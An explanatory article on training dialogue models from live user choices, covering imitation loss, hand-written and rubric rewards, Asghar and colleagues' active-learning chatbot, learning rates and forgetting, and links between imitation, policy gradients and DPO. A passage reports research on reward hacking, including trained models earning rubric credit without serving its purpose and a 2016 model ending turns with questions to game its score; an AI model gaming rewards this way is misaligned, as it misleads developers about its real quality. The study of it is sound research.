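# Training dialogue models from live human choices instead of hand-written rewards

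## What problem do live human choices solve?

A dialogue model is a computer program that reads a conversation and produces the next reply, like those behind chatbots and AI assistants. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it, and training changes those numbers. Developers do most of the training before the public uses the model, but they can also train it during a conversation. The model shows a person several candidate replies, and the person's pick, called a live choice, changes the weights. This way, developers don't have to write down beforehand what makes a reply good, which has proved hard to do.

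### Learning by imitation

A dialogue model builds its reply one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the conversation and the reply so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its words' probabilities. To choose a reply, the program can take the most probable word at every step, keep a list of promising partial replies and compare them, or draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities.

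Developers usually start by having the model imitate recorded conversations. They adjust the weights to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the words of the recorded reply that a person gave, and $\theta$ are the model's weights. A recorded word adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Lowering the loss therefore makes the recorded replies more probable.

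Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a network to predict the next line of dialogue using 62 million sentences of film subtitles. It held simple conversations and answered questions that mostly did not appear in its training data. It was also inconsistent. It said it was a lawyer when asked about its job, then said it was a doctor when next asked what it did. Vinyals and Le wrote that the model conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". People talk to exchange information over a longer stretch, and predicting the next line captures little of that.

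The best-known symptom was dull replies. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) asked a model trained on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines, "How old are you?" The top-ranked reply was "I don't know", with a geometric average probability of roughly 45% per word, compared with roughly 19% for "Twenty-five". "I don't know" fits almost any question and appears in 0.45% of the sentences in their subtitle data, which is a lot for one phrase. Suppose that 10 people in 100 dodge a question about their age in the same words, while the other 90 give ages spread fairly evenly over 60 different numbers. Each age then comes up only about once or twice, so the dodge is the most probable single reply.

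Csáky (2019), in *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models*, suspected that a loss which compares the model with one recorded reply at a time pushes it towards a bland average of all the good replies. Good replies to "How was your day?", for example, range from one word to a whole paragraph. Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, listed three existing explanations for dull replies: too little variability in the model, the wrong objective, and too weak an influence of the user's message on the reply. They added a fourth, over-confidence in a few words. *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss* (2019) traced that over-confidence to the loss, which favours frequent words.

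Li and colleagues kept the 2015 training and changed only how the reply was selected. The model produced a long list of possible replies, and they moved up those from which a second model could best predict the user's message. On Twitter conversations, the number of distinct word pairs, as a share of all words produced, rose from 0.107 to 0.270. The model could already produce more specific replies but ranked them too low, which suggests looking for a remedy in how replies are chosen.

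### Rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score for the act, and changes so that high-scoring acts become more likely. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes dialogue this way. The policy is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply given the conversation so far, and the reward is the score. The reward only grades the reply the model produced and, unlike a recorded reply, doesn't show the model what somebody else said at that point.

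The program must explore by sometimes sending replies that it doesn't rank first. If it always sent its top-ranked reply, it would receive no rewards for the others, and a better reply ranked fourth would never move up.

A policy gradient is a common way to turn rewards into changes of the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $y$ is the reply it produced, $R$ is the reward, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more probable. A large positive reward moves them far in that direction, and a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction.

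The source of $R$ is still unspecified. When a chatbot books restaurant tables, the developer can check whether it booked the table. Open-ended chat has no such test, and Gao and colleagues call the lack of a well-defined measure of success one of its main challenges. The obvious response is to write a measure by hand.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) proposes a hand-written reward for turns that are easy to answer, add something new, and follow from what came before.

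For ease of answering they drew up a list of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". They then measured how probable an imitation-trained model made each of these as a response to the new turn. The less probable the dull replies, the higher the score:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\frac{\log p(d_k \mid a)}{|d_k|}$$

The turn under assessment is $a$, the eight dull replies are $d_1$ to $d_8$, and $|d_k|$ is the number of words in $d_k$.

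For new information they compared two consecutive turns by the same speaker. The model represents each turn internally as a list of numbers, $h$, and the cosine of the angle between two such lists is close to 1 when the turns resemble each other:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_i, h_{i+1})$$

Near-repetition therefore scores about zero, and a fresh turn scores more.

Coherence guards against turns that score well on the first two counts and make no sense. It adds together how probable the turn is after the two previous turns, $p$ and $q$, and how well a model running backwards could recover $q$ from the turn:

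$$r_3 = \frac{\log p(a \mid q, p)}{|a|} + \frac{\log p_{\text{back}}(q \mid a)}{|q|}$$

The total reward was $0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$, with weights set by the researchers. Training used policy gradients to increase this reward in conversations between two copies of the model, with no human involvement. Each conversation started from a subtitle line and lasted up to five turns.

The reward improved whole conversations more than single replies. Simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 2.68 for plain imitation and 3.40 for a model based on the 2015 selection idea. These averages somewhat overstate the improvement, because a conversation ended when one side produced a stock dull phrase or repeated itself, which is close to what the reward discouraged. Human judgments are better evidence. When shown five-turn conversations, judges preferred the new model in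 72% of cases and the 2015-style model in 12%. For single replies, they preferred the new model in 40% of cases and the 2015-style model in 36%.

### What written criteria miss

In some of the failed conversations, the two copies asked each other's name and age over and over. The second criterion compares a turn only with the same speaker's previous turn, so it misses longer cycles. Other conversations wandered off the subject. The model also learned to end turns with a question ("I'm 16, why are you asking?"), a simple trick for making a turn easy to answer. No term in the formula depends on whether a reply is true or suits the person reading it. Li and colleagues conceded that their reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation" and that real rewards from humans would be better.

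Developers have since tried to solve the problem with much better criteria than the 2016 formulas, using rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a second AI model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or unmet. *RARE* (2026) notes that people write some rubrics and language models write others. The judge can detect things that no 2016 formula could, such as whether an answer mentions a drug's side effects.

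Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much reward hacking occurs in training on medical and science questions. Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. It was common when the judge was weak. The researchers had three stronger models check the criteria for which the judge had just begun to give credit. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

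A better judge did not solve the other half of the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model before training. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubric mostly rewarded answers for what they included and did not specify those other failings. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026), whose tests included ordinary chat, found the same pattern within the rubric, where some of the qualities that make up the total score get worse as the total rises.

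Written criteria still have advantages. A developer can read them, argue about them, change one without touching the rest, and use them to score any number of replies without a human judge. The 2026 papers by Xia and colleagues and on *RARE* both propose repairing rubrics rather than abandoning them. But after ten years of improvement, the criteria still don't fully match what makes a reply good, though the mismatches have changed.

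### A choice instead of a formula

In *Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Asghar, Poupart and colleagues (2016) dropped the hand-written criteria and had users pick the best of five chatbot replies by whatever standard they liked. A user can weigh relevance, tone and wit at once, along with qualities nobody thought to list. The same reasoning lies behind the larger field of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which arose mainly to handle goals that are hard to specify, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In the current recipe Lambert describes, developers still begin with imitation, then train on human preferences, and then on tasks where a program can check the answer.

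Collecting live choices takes human time. Gao and colleagues explain that the 2016 experiment used simulated conversations because thousands or tens of thousands of turns with real users would have cost far too much. A choice also doesn't show why someone made it. Someone who chooses "Why not?" may like its curiosity or just its brevity.

Asghar and colleagues give an example in which a user types "I don't want to work today" and picks "Why not?" from candidate replies that include "I wish I could" and "Aww". When the user types the same line again later in the conversation, "Why not?" heads the list. Three distinctions describe this example and apply to every system that learns from people.

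The first distinction is between online and batch training. The example was online training because the weights changed right after the pick, and the updated model produced the next set of candidates. In batch training, the developer would have stored the pick with thousands of others, all collected from a fixed model, and trained on them afterwards. Some writers use the word "online" more narrowly. Csáky, for example, keeps "on-line" for cases where a human teacher supplies the reward. Online training in the wider sense used here needs no human, and the two chatbots that talked to each other in 2016 are an example.

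Feedback can also be explicit or implicit. The pick was explicit, a deliberate judgement. If the program had sent "Why not?" on its own, a developer could still have inferred from the next message, about bed and pizza, that the reply had kept the conversation going. Implicit feedback like this doesn't interrupt the user, which is why Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for it in chat logs in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Training on it improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

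Last, a human judgement can update the policy directly or through a reward model. Picking "Why not?" directly raised the probability of that reply. Alternatively, many such picks can be used to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much people would like a reply, and its scores then guide the policy.

These three distinctions are independent, and two systems that both "learn from users" can differ on all of them. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read a model's answers. Training a reward model on these recordings as well as the text raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%. The workers gave implicit feedback, which was collected in advance and passed through a reward model, whereas the user who picked "Why not?" gave explicit feedback that changed the chatbot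 immediately.

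## How does a chatbot learn from one choice at a time?

The chatbot that learned to answer "Why not?" was small even for 2016. Asghar and colleagues gave it an encoder, which reads the user's message, and a decoder, which writes the reply. Each was a single layer of 300 LSTM (long short-term memory) units. An LSTM unit carries a number from word to word and adjusts it along the way, so the start of a sentence can affect what the network does at the end. Today's assistants have a different design and billions of weights, and this chatbot's scores are outdated, but its training is simple enough to follow in full. Its designers also faced a trade-off between learning and forgetting that people who train far larger models still have to manage.

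### Before the first choice

A network with random weights produces random words, and nobody could pick a good reply from five strings of nonsense. Asghar and colleagues therefore began with two rounds of imitation, using the cross-entropy loss on ten pairs of lines at a time. The first round used 300,000 pairs from the Cornell Movie Dialogs Corpus, each consisting of a line from a film and the answer to it. (Asghar (2019), in *Emotion-Aware and Human-Like Autonomous Agents*, a doctoral thesis that retells the experiment, gives the figure as 220,000.)

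The model learned grammar from the film lines, but film characters don't talk the way people type to a chatbot. So the second round used 8,000 pairs from the public logs of Jabberwacky, an online chatbot that picks its answers from stored lines. After both rounds the model still gave short, dull and often irrelevant answers. It answered "Do you have any kids?" with "I have no!" and "Why did Donald Trump win?" with "You are!"

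### Five replies that differ

From this point on, the model showed its user five candidate replies at every turn. Asghar and colleagues found that a shorter list usually left out a good reply and that a longer one took too much reading.

The usual way to get five replies from such a model is beam search. The program keeps the five most probable partial replies, extends each by every possible next word, keeps the five most probable again, and repeats. Most of the final five usually share one highly probable beginning, so they end up nearly identical. On a poster about the work, Asghar and colleagues give the example of "I don't care!" and "I don't care." The model can learn only about punctuation from a user's choice between those two.

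Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, proposed a remedy. They split the search into groups and run the groups in order, and each group pays a penalty for words that earlier groups have already used. In the chatbot, every group held a single reply. When the program chooses the word at position $t$ of a reply, it scores each word $w$ like this:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log p(w \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - \lambda \, n_t(w)$$

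Here $x$ is the user's message, $y_1$ to $y_{t-1}$ are the words of this reply so far, and $n_t(w)$ is the number of earlier replies with the word $w$ at position $t$. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 40% as the first word, "No" 15% and "Why" 10%, and $\lambda$ is 1.5. The first reply starts with "I". For the second reply, the penalty effectively divides the probability of "I" by about 4.5, to 9%, so the reply starts with "No". For the third, the penalty also lowers "No" to about 3%, so the reply starts with "Why", which is still at 10%. Asghar and colleagues made the penalty especially strong for first words, because a different first word tends to lead to a different sentence.

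Vijayakumar and colleagues observed that if $\lambda$ is too high, the penalty overrides the model's learned grammar, and the chatbot did offer its users the reply "I wish i could robot". The penalty also compares words position by position, so it misses repeated words that have shifted one place along. Vijayakumar and colleagues tried more elaborate penalties, including one for repeated phrases and one for synonyms, but the simple count did best.

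The method was tested on image captions, questions about images, and translation, but not on conversation. People preferred its captions to those of ordinary beam search 60% of the time overall. They showed no preference for simple pictures, but chose its captions about 83% of the time for the most complex ones. Variety therefore helped most when there were many good things to write, and most chat messages also have many good replies.

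*Online Sequence-to-Sequence Active Learning for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (Asghar, Poupart and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the paper, used a cruder method that took the five most probable first words and let the model complete each one.

### From a keystroke to new weights

Each turn of the conversation then ran as follows:

1. The user types a message.
2. The program generates five candidate replies and lists them with the most probable first, an order that may favour the top one.
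3. The user types a digit to pick a reply, or writes a better one.
4. The program pairs the message with that reply, computes the cross-entropy loss for this one pair, and adjusts the weights once.
5. The user responds to the reply, and the updated model generates the next five candidates.

The user could also skip the choice, which left the weights unchanged. Asghar and colleagues call the choice a form of reinforcement, but the update is the same imitation step as in the first two rounds. The only differences are that the program now imitates a reply that a person has just approved instead of a recorded one, and that it learns from one pair at a time instead of ten.

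The calculation does not use the four rejected replies. They become less probable only because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1.

The pair also leaves out everything before the latest message. A user chooses a reply with the whole conversation in mind, but the update links that reply only to the latest message. A user who picks a cheerful reply because the last three were gloomy teaches the model to give that reply to that message, whatever came before it. Asghar and colleagues left learning from context for future work.

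A single update didn't always have the same effect. The early version of the paper by Asghar and colleagues includes a 22-turn transcript in which the user sometimes repeats a message. When the user first asked "What's up?", they picked "Many things", which was fifth on the list. When they asked again, it was first. Another reply picked from fifth place, about having the user's soul, rose only to second.

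Replies that the user wrote could take longer to learn than replies picked from the list. The user typed "Unfortunately I don't know any jokes" as the answer to "Definitely!", and the next list contained fragments such as "I don't know any" but not the whole sentence. This is probably because any reply on the list is already fairly probable, while one the user makes up can start with a much lower probability.

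The chatbot seems to have applied one lesson to a slightly different message. The user wrote "Oh don't go!" as the answer to "Lol, I have to go now". When the user then typed "I have to go now", its top candidate was "Please don't go!", which had not been among the previous candidates.

### How far should one choice move the model?

Asghar and colleagues wanted one-shot learning, in which a single choice makes the chosen reply the model's most probable answer to that message. Suppose the model gives "Ok" a probability of 20% and "Why not?" a probability of 5%. For "Why not?" to become more probable than "Ok", the ratio of its probability to that of "Ok" has to grow more than fourfold. If one update multiplies that ratio by 5, a single pick is enough. If one update multiplies it by 1.5, the user has to pick "Why not?" four times.

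The setting that controls this is the learning rate, the step size $\alpha$ in the weight update. The chatbot used an optimiser called Adam, a standard rule for turning gradients into weight changes, where the gradient says how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Kingma and Ba, in *Adam* (2014), give the change in a weight as:

$$\Delta = \alpha \, \frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}}$$

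Here $\hat{m}$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and $\hat{v}$ is a running average of their squares. If every gradient were 100 times larger, the top and bottom of the fraction would both be 100 times larger, and the change would stay the same. On the first update the fraction is exactly 1 or −1. Later it is usually closer to 0, especially when successive gradients point in different directions. Each update therefore moves a weight by roughly $\alpha$ at most, however large the gradient is, which makes the learning rate a convenient way to limit how much any one choice can change the model.

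Asghar and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1. The trainer used the same 200 messages and replies each time, and judges then rated the resulting model's answers. Quality dropped sharply at the higher rates. The researchers believed that large steps made the weights unstable, so the model forgot what it had learned earlier.

This can happen because the model does not store each answer separately. The weights that produce a reply to "I don't want to work today" also produce the replies to every other message, and they hold the grammar learned from the films. A large step towards "Why not?" changes the other replies and the grammar too, and the update includes no check that those replies still make sense.

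Asghar and colleagues decided that a learning rate of 0.005, five times the rate in their outline of the algorithm, gave the best balance between one-shot learning and stability. They based this on ratings of the same test messages that they used to evaluate the chatbot, and they describe no separate set for tuning. The value suits only this network and this kind of data, but the problem of balancing one-shot learning against stability is more general.

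Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, worked out how much a single update can damage what a language model already knows. They measure forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on old tasks, and under some standard mathematical assumptions they proved this limit:

$$\text{forgetting in one step} \le C_1\, \alpha \sqrt{L} + C_2\, \alpha^2 L$$

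$L$ is the loss on the new examples before the update, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Surprising examples, which have a high loss, can therefore cause the most forgetting. A reply that the user writes because none of the five will do is likely to be one of these. This makes one-shot learning difficult, because the model needs a large step to learn the reply at once, and the limit on forgetting is higher for larger steps.

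Lowering the learning rate can protect what a model already knows, but it also limits how much the model learns. Prashant and colleagues taught a model with 4 billion weights facts about invented authors. At a normal rate, its accuracy on questions about them rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but its scores on four general tests fell by an average of 9.6 points. At a small fixed rate, the general scores fell by only 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%. The researchers then made the rate inversely proportional to the square root of the loss, so that the model took smaller steps on surprising text and larger ones as the text became more predictable to it. Accuracy on the new facts reached 83.3%, and the general scores didn't fall. However, the model could go through its fixed collections of text repeatedly, whereas a user in a conversation gives each answer once and may expect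 to see the result straight away.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports better results with fixed rates. It also reports a threshold above which old abilities collapse, mostly those that involve writing an answer rather than choosing one. Below the threshold, well-chosen settings brought similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. Smaller batches generally did at least as well as larger ones, which is encouraging for live choices, where the batch is a single pair. The two papers' results may differ because Prashant and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that the model knew little about.

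A larger model doesn't solve the problem. The experiments in *Tune for Retention* had much the same outcome with a model of 14 billion weights. Longer initial training can even make forgetting worse, according to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), because the model then learns new things and loses old ones more quickly. That paper, too, found that low learning rates help preserve the model's earlier abilities.

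### What 200 choices changed

To evaluate the chatbot, Asghar and colleagues had one person train it with 200 messages he chose himself. They then picked 100 of those messages at random and reworded them, changing "How's it going?" to "How are you doing?" and "I hate you" to "I don't like you!" Five judges, not including the trainer, marked each of the chatbot's answers as good or bad on four qualities. One was whether the answer was engaging, meaning that it encouraged the user to keep talking, for example by asking a question.

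The table gives the average share of answers that the judges marked as good at each stage of training.

| Quality | After film lines | After chat logs | After 200 live interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 79% | 81% | 88% |
| Relevant | 37% | 44% | 63% |
| Interesting | 14% | 21% | 42% |
| Engaging | 8% | 15% | 29% |

After live training, relevance rose by 19 percentage points, interest by 21, engagement by 14 and coherence by 7. The test used only 100 messages, so a different set could easily have shifted any of these differences by 5 or 6 points. The gain in coherence may therefore be noise, but the other three are probably too large for that.

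The gains are also larger than those from the 8,000 chat pairs, which added 7 points to each of the same three qualities. But the test favoured the live choices, so it may overstate how much more useful a live choice is than a pair from a log. For every test message, the trainer had already approved or written an answer to a message that meant the same thing. The model got no such help from the chat logs.

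Because of this, the scores mainly measure whether the model could recognise a reworded message and reuse what it had learned. It often could, which was a real result for a network of this size. But the judges found 37% of its answers irrelevant, even though it had already received a suitable answer to almost the same message. It answered "Life can be very cruel sometimes" with "It takes two to know two" both before and after live training. The scores give little idea of how it would handle subjects the trainer had never raised.

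Unlike the chatbot, modern language models start out able to tell that "How's it going?" and "How are you doing?" mean the same thing, and they rarely answer either incoherently. The chatbot could gain 19 points in relevance because more than half of its answers had been irrelevant.

Asghar and colleagues also varied the number of interactions, up to 500. Quality improved slowly and almost levelled off after about 300, though they maintain that learning continued because the curve still rose slightly. The test may partly explain the levelling-off. If it covered only 100 of the trainer's original messages, lessons about anything else would hardly affect the score. The researchers suggest that learning to connect similar messages could take thousands of interactions, but they didn't run the experiment that long.

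### Did the choices do the work?

A smaller experiment gives the best evidence that the choices themselves shaped the model. Asghar and colleagues made three copies of the model after training it on the chat logs. One person then trained each copy with 100 interactions, acting cheerful with one, gloomy with another and rude with the last. Afterwards, when asked "How do you feel?", the cheerful copy answered "Amazing, and you?", the gloomy one answered "I'm not in the mood", and the rude one answered "Buzz off".

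The copies had the same starting weights, trainer and number of interactions, so the feedback, rather than extra training alone, must have made them sound so different. It is harder to tell how reliably the feedback did this, because the paper gives six sample messages and no ratings. The sample messages were again rewordings of messages used in training.

Some of the personality was already in the model. The rude copy answered "What's up?" with a line about going back in time to kill the user's parents. Nearly the same line appears among the candidates at the second turn of the early transcript, when the user had made only one choice. Choosing among candidates could therefore bring out a manner the model had learned from its training data, without the trainer writing any of it.

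The main experiment doesn't compare live training with ordinary batch training on the same data. It shows that a model trained on 200 additional pairs did better than the same model without them, which could be true whether it learned from them live or in batches. One could test whether live training matters by training another copy on the same 200 messages and approved replies in ordinary batches, then having the same judges rate both. If the two scored alike, the live conversation would have been useful only for collecting the data.

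We might expect a difference because in a live conversation the candidates improve as the model does, so later picks are between better replies, and the user's next message depends on the reply they just chose. In the learning-rate tests, the trainer reused the same 200 messages and replies each time, so what the model learned from no longer depended on the candidates it offered. It still learned at suitable rates, so these effects may not have mattered much. But it received the pairs one at a time, so the tests don't show how it would have done with batches.

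The feedback also came from a single person. Five other people agreed that the answers had improved, so the model had not learned purely one person's taste. But people agree much more about relevance than about jokes, rudeness or how long an answer should be. Asghar and colleagues note in slides for a talk about the work that the chatbot could learn from several users at once, but they didn't test this. The trainer who wanted cheerful replies and the one who wanted rude ones used separate copies of the chatbot, because on a shared copy each would have kept undoing the other's training.

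The trainer could also write replies, so it is hard to attribute the result to choosing. A written reply is a demonstration that can introduce words and ideas no candidate contained, while picking can only promote replies the model could already produce. In the early transcript, the user wrote the reply in 7 of the 22 turns. Asghar and colleagues don't report the proportion for the 200 interactions behind the main result, and they didn't run a version in which the trainer could only pick.

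## Does imitating the chosen reply count as reinforcement learning?

Asghar and colleagues called the user's choice a form of reinforcement, but their 2016 chatbot learned from it by ordinary imitation. Imitating the chosen reply can be the same calculation as rewarding it, so both descriptions can be right. However, it works like normal reinforcement learning only if the chatbot draws its candidate replies at random from its own policy, which theirs didn't do.

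### One step, two descriptions

Suppose the program shows $K$ candidate replies, $y_1$ to $y_K$, to the message $x$. A policy gradient adds up a contribution from each of them:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$$

Now give the chosen reply $y_c$ a reward of 1 and the others a reward of 0. Every term but one disappears:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

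The cross-entropy loss for the chosen reply is $-\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$. A gradient step on this loss changes the weights in exactly the same way as a REINFORCE step that gives the chosen reply a reward of 1, with the same learning rate.

This is only algebra, and it holds wherever the candidates came from. But a policy gradient is useful because, on average, it moves the weights towards higher expected reward, and that depends on how the program produced the replies. If it drew all $K$ independently from the policy, the average update is:

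$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \alpha \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, H(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Imitating the chosen reply is an ordinary policy gradient with $H(y)$ as the reward, where $H(y)$ is $K$ times the probability that the user picks $y$ when it appears beside $K-1$ other samples.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derived this factor in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* for models that developers retrain on the outputs users pick, such as image generators that offer four pictures at a time. They assumed that each output has a fixed appeal and that users pick it with probability proportional to that appeal. Even then, the reward depends on the other candidates. A reply with an appeal of 2 wins 33% of the time against four replies with an appeal of 1, but only 11% of the time against four with an appeal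 of 4. With five candidates, its effective reward therefore falls from 1.67 to 0.56.

The average effective reward under the policy is always 1, because every list has exactly one winner. If all the chatbot's replies improve together, the reward doesn't rise, so developers can't use it to track progress. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) uses the same link between imitation and policy gradients for maths, but avoids this problem by keeping every correct answer. Five sampled answers can all be correct, whereas a user picks one reply even from five bad ones.

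Ferbach and colleagues also studied what happens when a model is repeatedly retrained on users' picks. The average appeal of its outputs rises each round, and it rises more when the outputs differ more in appeal. In the end, the model produces only the most appealing outputs that it could originally produce. For very long lists, $t$ rounds give the same policy as a standard objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The penalty's weight is $1/t$, so it shrinks each round. These results assume that users' tastes stay fixed and that the model learns each round's picks perfectly. A chatbot that takes one small training step per pick would only roughly follow the same path.

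### Beam search and written replies

The 2016 chatbot chose its five candidate replies by diverse beam search, which has no randomness. If it had sampled them instead, a reply with a probability of 40% would have filled two of the five places on average. Beam search gives that reply one place, the same as a reply with a probability of 2%.

Showing users every possible reply once, instead of sampling replies from the model, changes what the model learns even when users have no preference. Suppose there are three possible replies, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If users pick at random, each reply wins a third of the time, so the updates lower the first reply's probability and raise the third's until all three are equally probable. With sampling, the first reply would appear and win more often, and the average update would be zero.

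Beam search never shows most replies, so the data has no examples of them to weight. Developers therefore can't correct for the unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to rarely shown examples, as they sometimes do elsewhere.

A reply written by the user breaks the condition in a different way. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, compared imitation with a program that samples its own replies and earns a reward of 1 only when it produces the example exactly. For the example reply $y^*$, they found:

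$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the sampled reply matches the example and 0 otherwise. The fraction in front is the difference between imitation and an ordinary policy gradient. If the model gives the user's sentence a probability of 1 in 10,000, a program that sampled its own replies would produce it about once in 10,000 attempts. Imitation makes the same update without waiting for that sample. *GFT* (2026) derives the same formula and calls imitation a degenerate case of reinforcement learning.

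Wu and colleagues blame this extra weight for unstable training and poor generalisation. They cancelled it by multiplying the loss on each word by the probability the model gave that word. On five maths tests, a model with 1.5 billion weights gained 15.7 points on average, compared with 2.1 points from ordinary imitation. The same fix could be a bad idea for live corrections. Users usually write a reply because the model didn't offer it, and the fix would make the model learn least from the words to which it gave the lowest probability.

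### What one pick does to three replies

A small example shows how the size and type of the update matter. Suppose a policy has just three possible replies and keeps a separate score $z$ for each. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3}}$$

The three replies start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the user picks the third. An imitation step of size 1 raises the third reply's score by $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and lowers the other two scores by their replies' probabilities, 0.5 and 0.3. A step of size 0.1 changes each score by a tenth as much.

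The program could instead compare the chosen reply with one rejected reply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, does this with the following loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the chosen reply, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The reference policy $\pi_0$ is usually a copy of the model from before this training. The bracket measures how much further the model has moved from $\pi_0$ towards the chosen reply than towards the rejected one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference counts.

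If the first reply is the rejected one, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference equals the current policy, the bracket is zero. A step of size 1 then raises the third score by 0.5 and lowers the first by 0.5.

| Reply | Before | Imitation, step 1 | Imitation, step 0.1 | Pairwise, step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Third (chosen) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

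The large imitation step lets the model learn from a single choice. With the small step, the user would have to pick the third reply eight times before it overtook the first.

Imitation takes the most probability from the most probable unchosen reply, whether or not the user saw it. The pairwise step lowers only the score of the rejected reply in the comparison. The second reply's score stays the same, and its probability rises slightly because the first reply loses more probability than the third gains. The pairwise step also shrinks as the model learns the preference. If the user made the same choice again, the two scores would each move by 0.27 instead of 0.5.

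In a real network, replies share weights, so pushing one down can have side effects, and the example gives some idea of them. If the program only pushed the first reply down, with a step of size 1, the probabilities would become 0.32, 0.43 and 0.26, a more even spread. If it only pushed the third reply down, they would become 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07, with most of the third reply's lost probability going to the favourite.

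Researchers disagree about whether learning from rejected outputs preserves variety. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that it does in maths, where making a wrong step less likely spreads its probability among the alternatives. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that models quickly lost variety when they learned only from correct answers. But in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), negative updates concentrated probability on outputs that were already dominant, while positive updates spread it out. The results may differ because the maths models learned from their own answers, which were fairly probable to begin with, whereas the *Learning Dynamics* result comes partly from an experiment with random sequences. Live choices are more like the maths case, because the chosen reply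 usually comes from the model itself. Imitating only the chosen replies would therefore probably reduce variety over time.

Ignoring the rejected replies makes training more stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that imitation has a natural limit, because a reply's probability can't rise above 1. But training that pushes down rejected replies can keep lowering the logarithm of their probability forever, and the model can break down completely as a result.

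### Picks that express no preference

Suppose the program samples its candidates from the policy, but the user finds them equally good and picks at random. The user then chooses each reply as often as the policy produces it. With an imitation step of size 1, the third reply's score rises by 0.8 when it is chosen, which happens 20% of the time, and falls by 0.2 otherwise, so the average change is zero. The same holds for the other two replies.

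Single runs can still drift a long way. If the third reply happens to win first, its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.46, which makes it more likely to appear and win again. A second win raises it to 0.66. In about 9% of runs, the reply would win both times, and the chatbot would acquire a strong habit that no user had asked for. With a step of 0.1, two wins would raise the probability only to 0.24, and later picks would have more chance to correct it.

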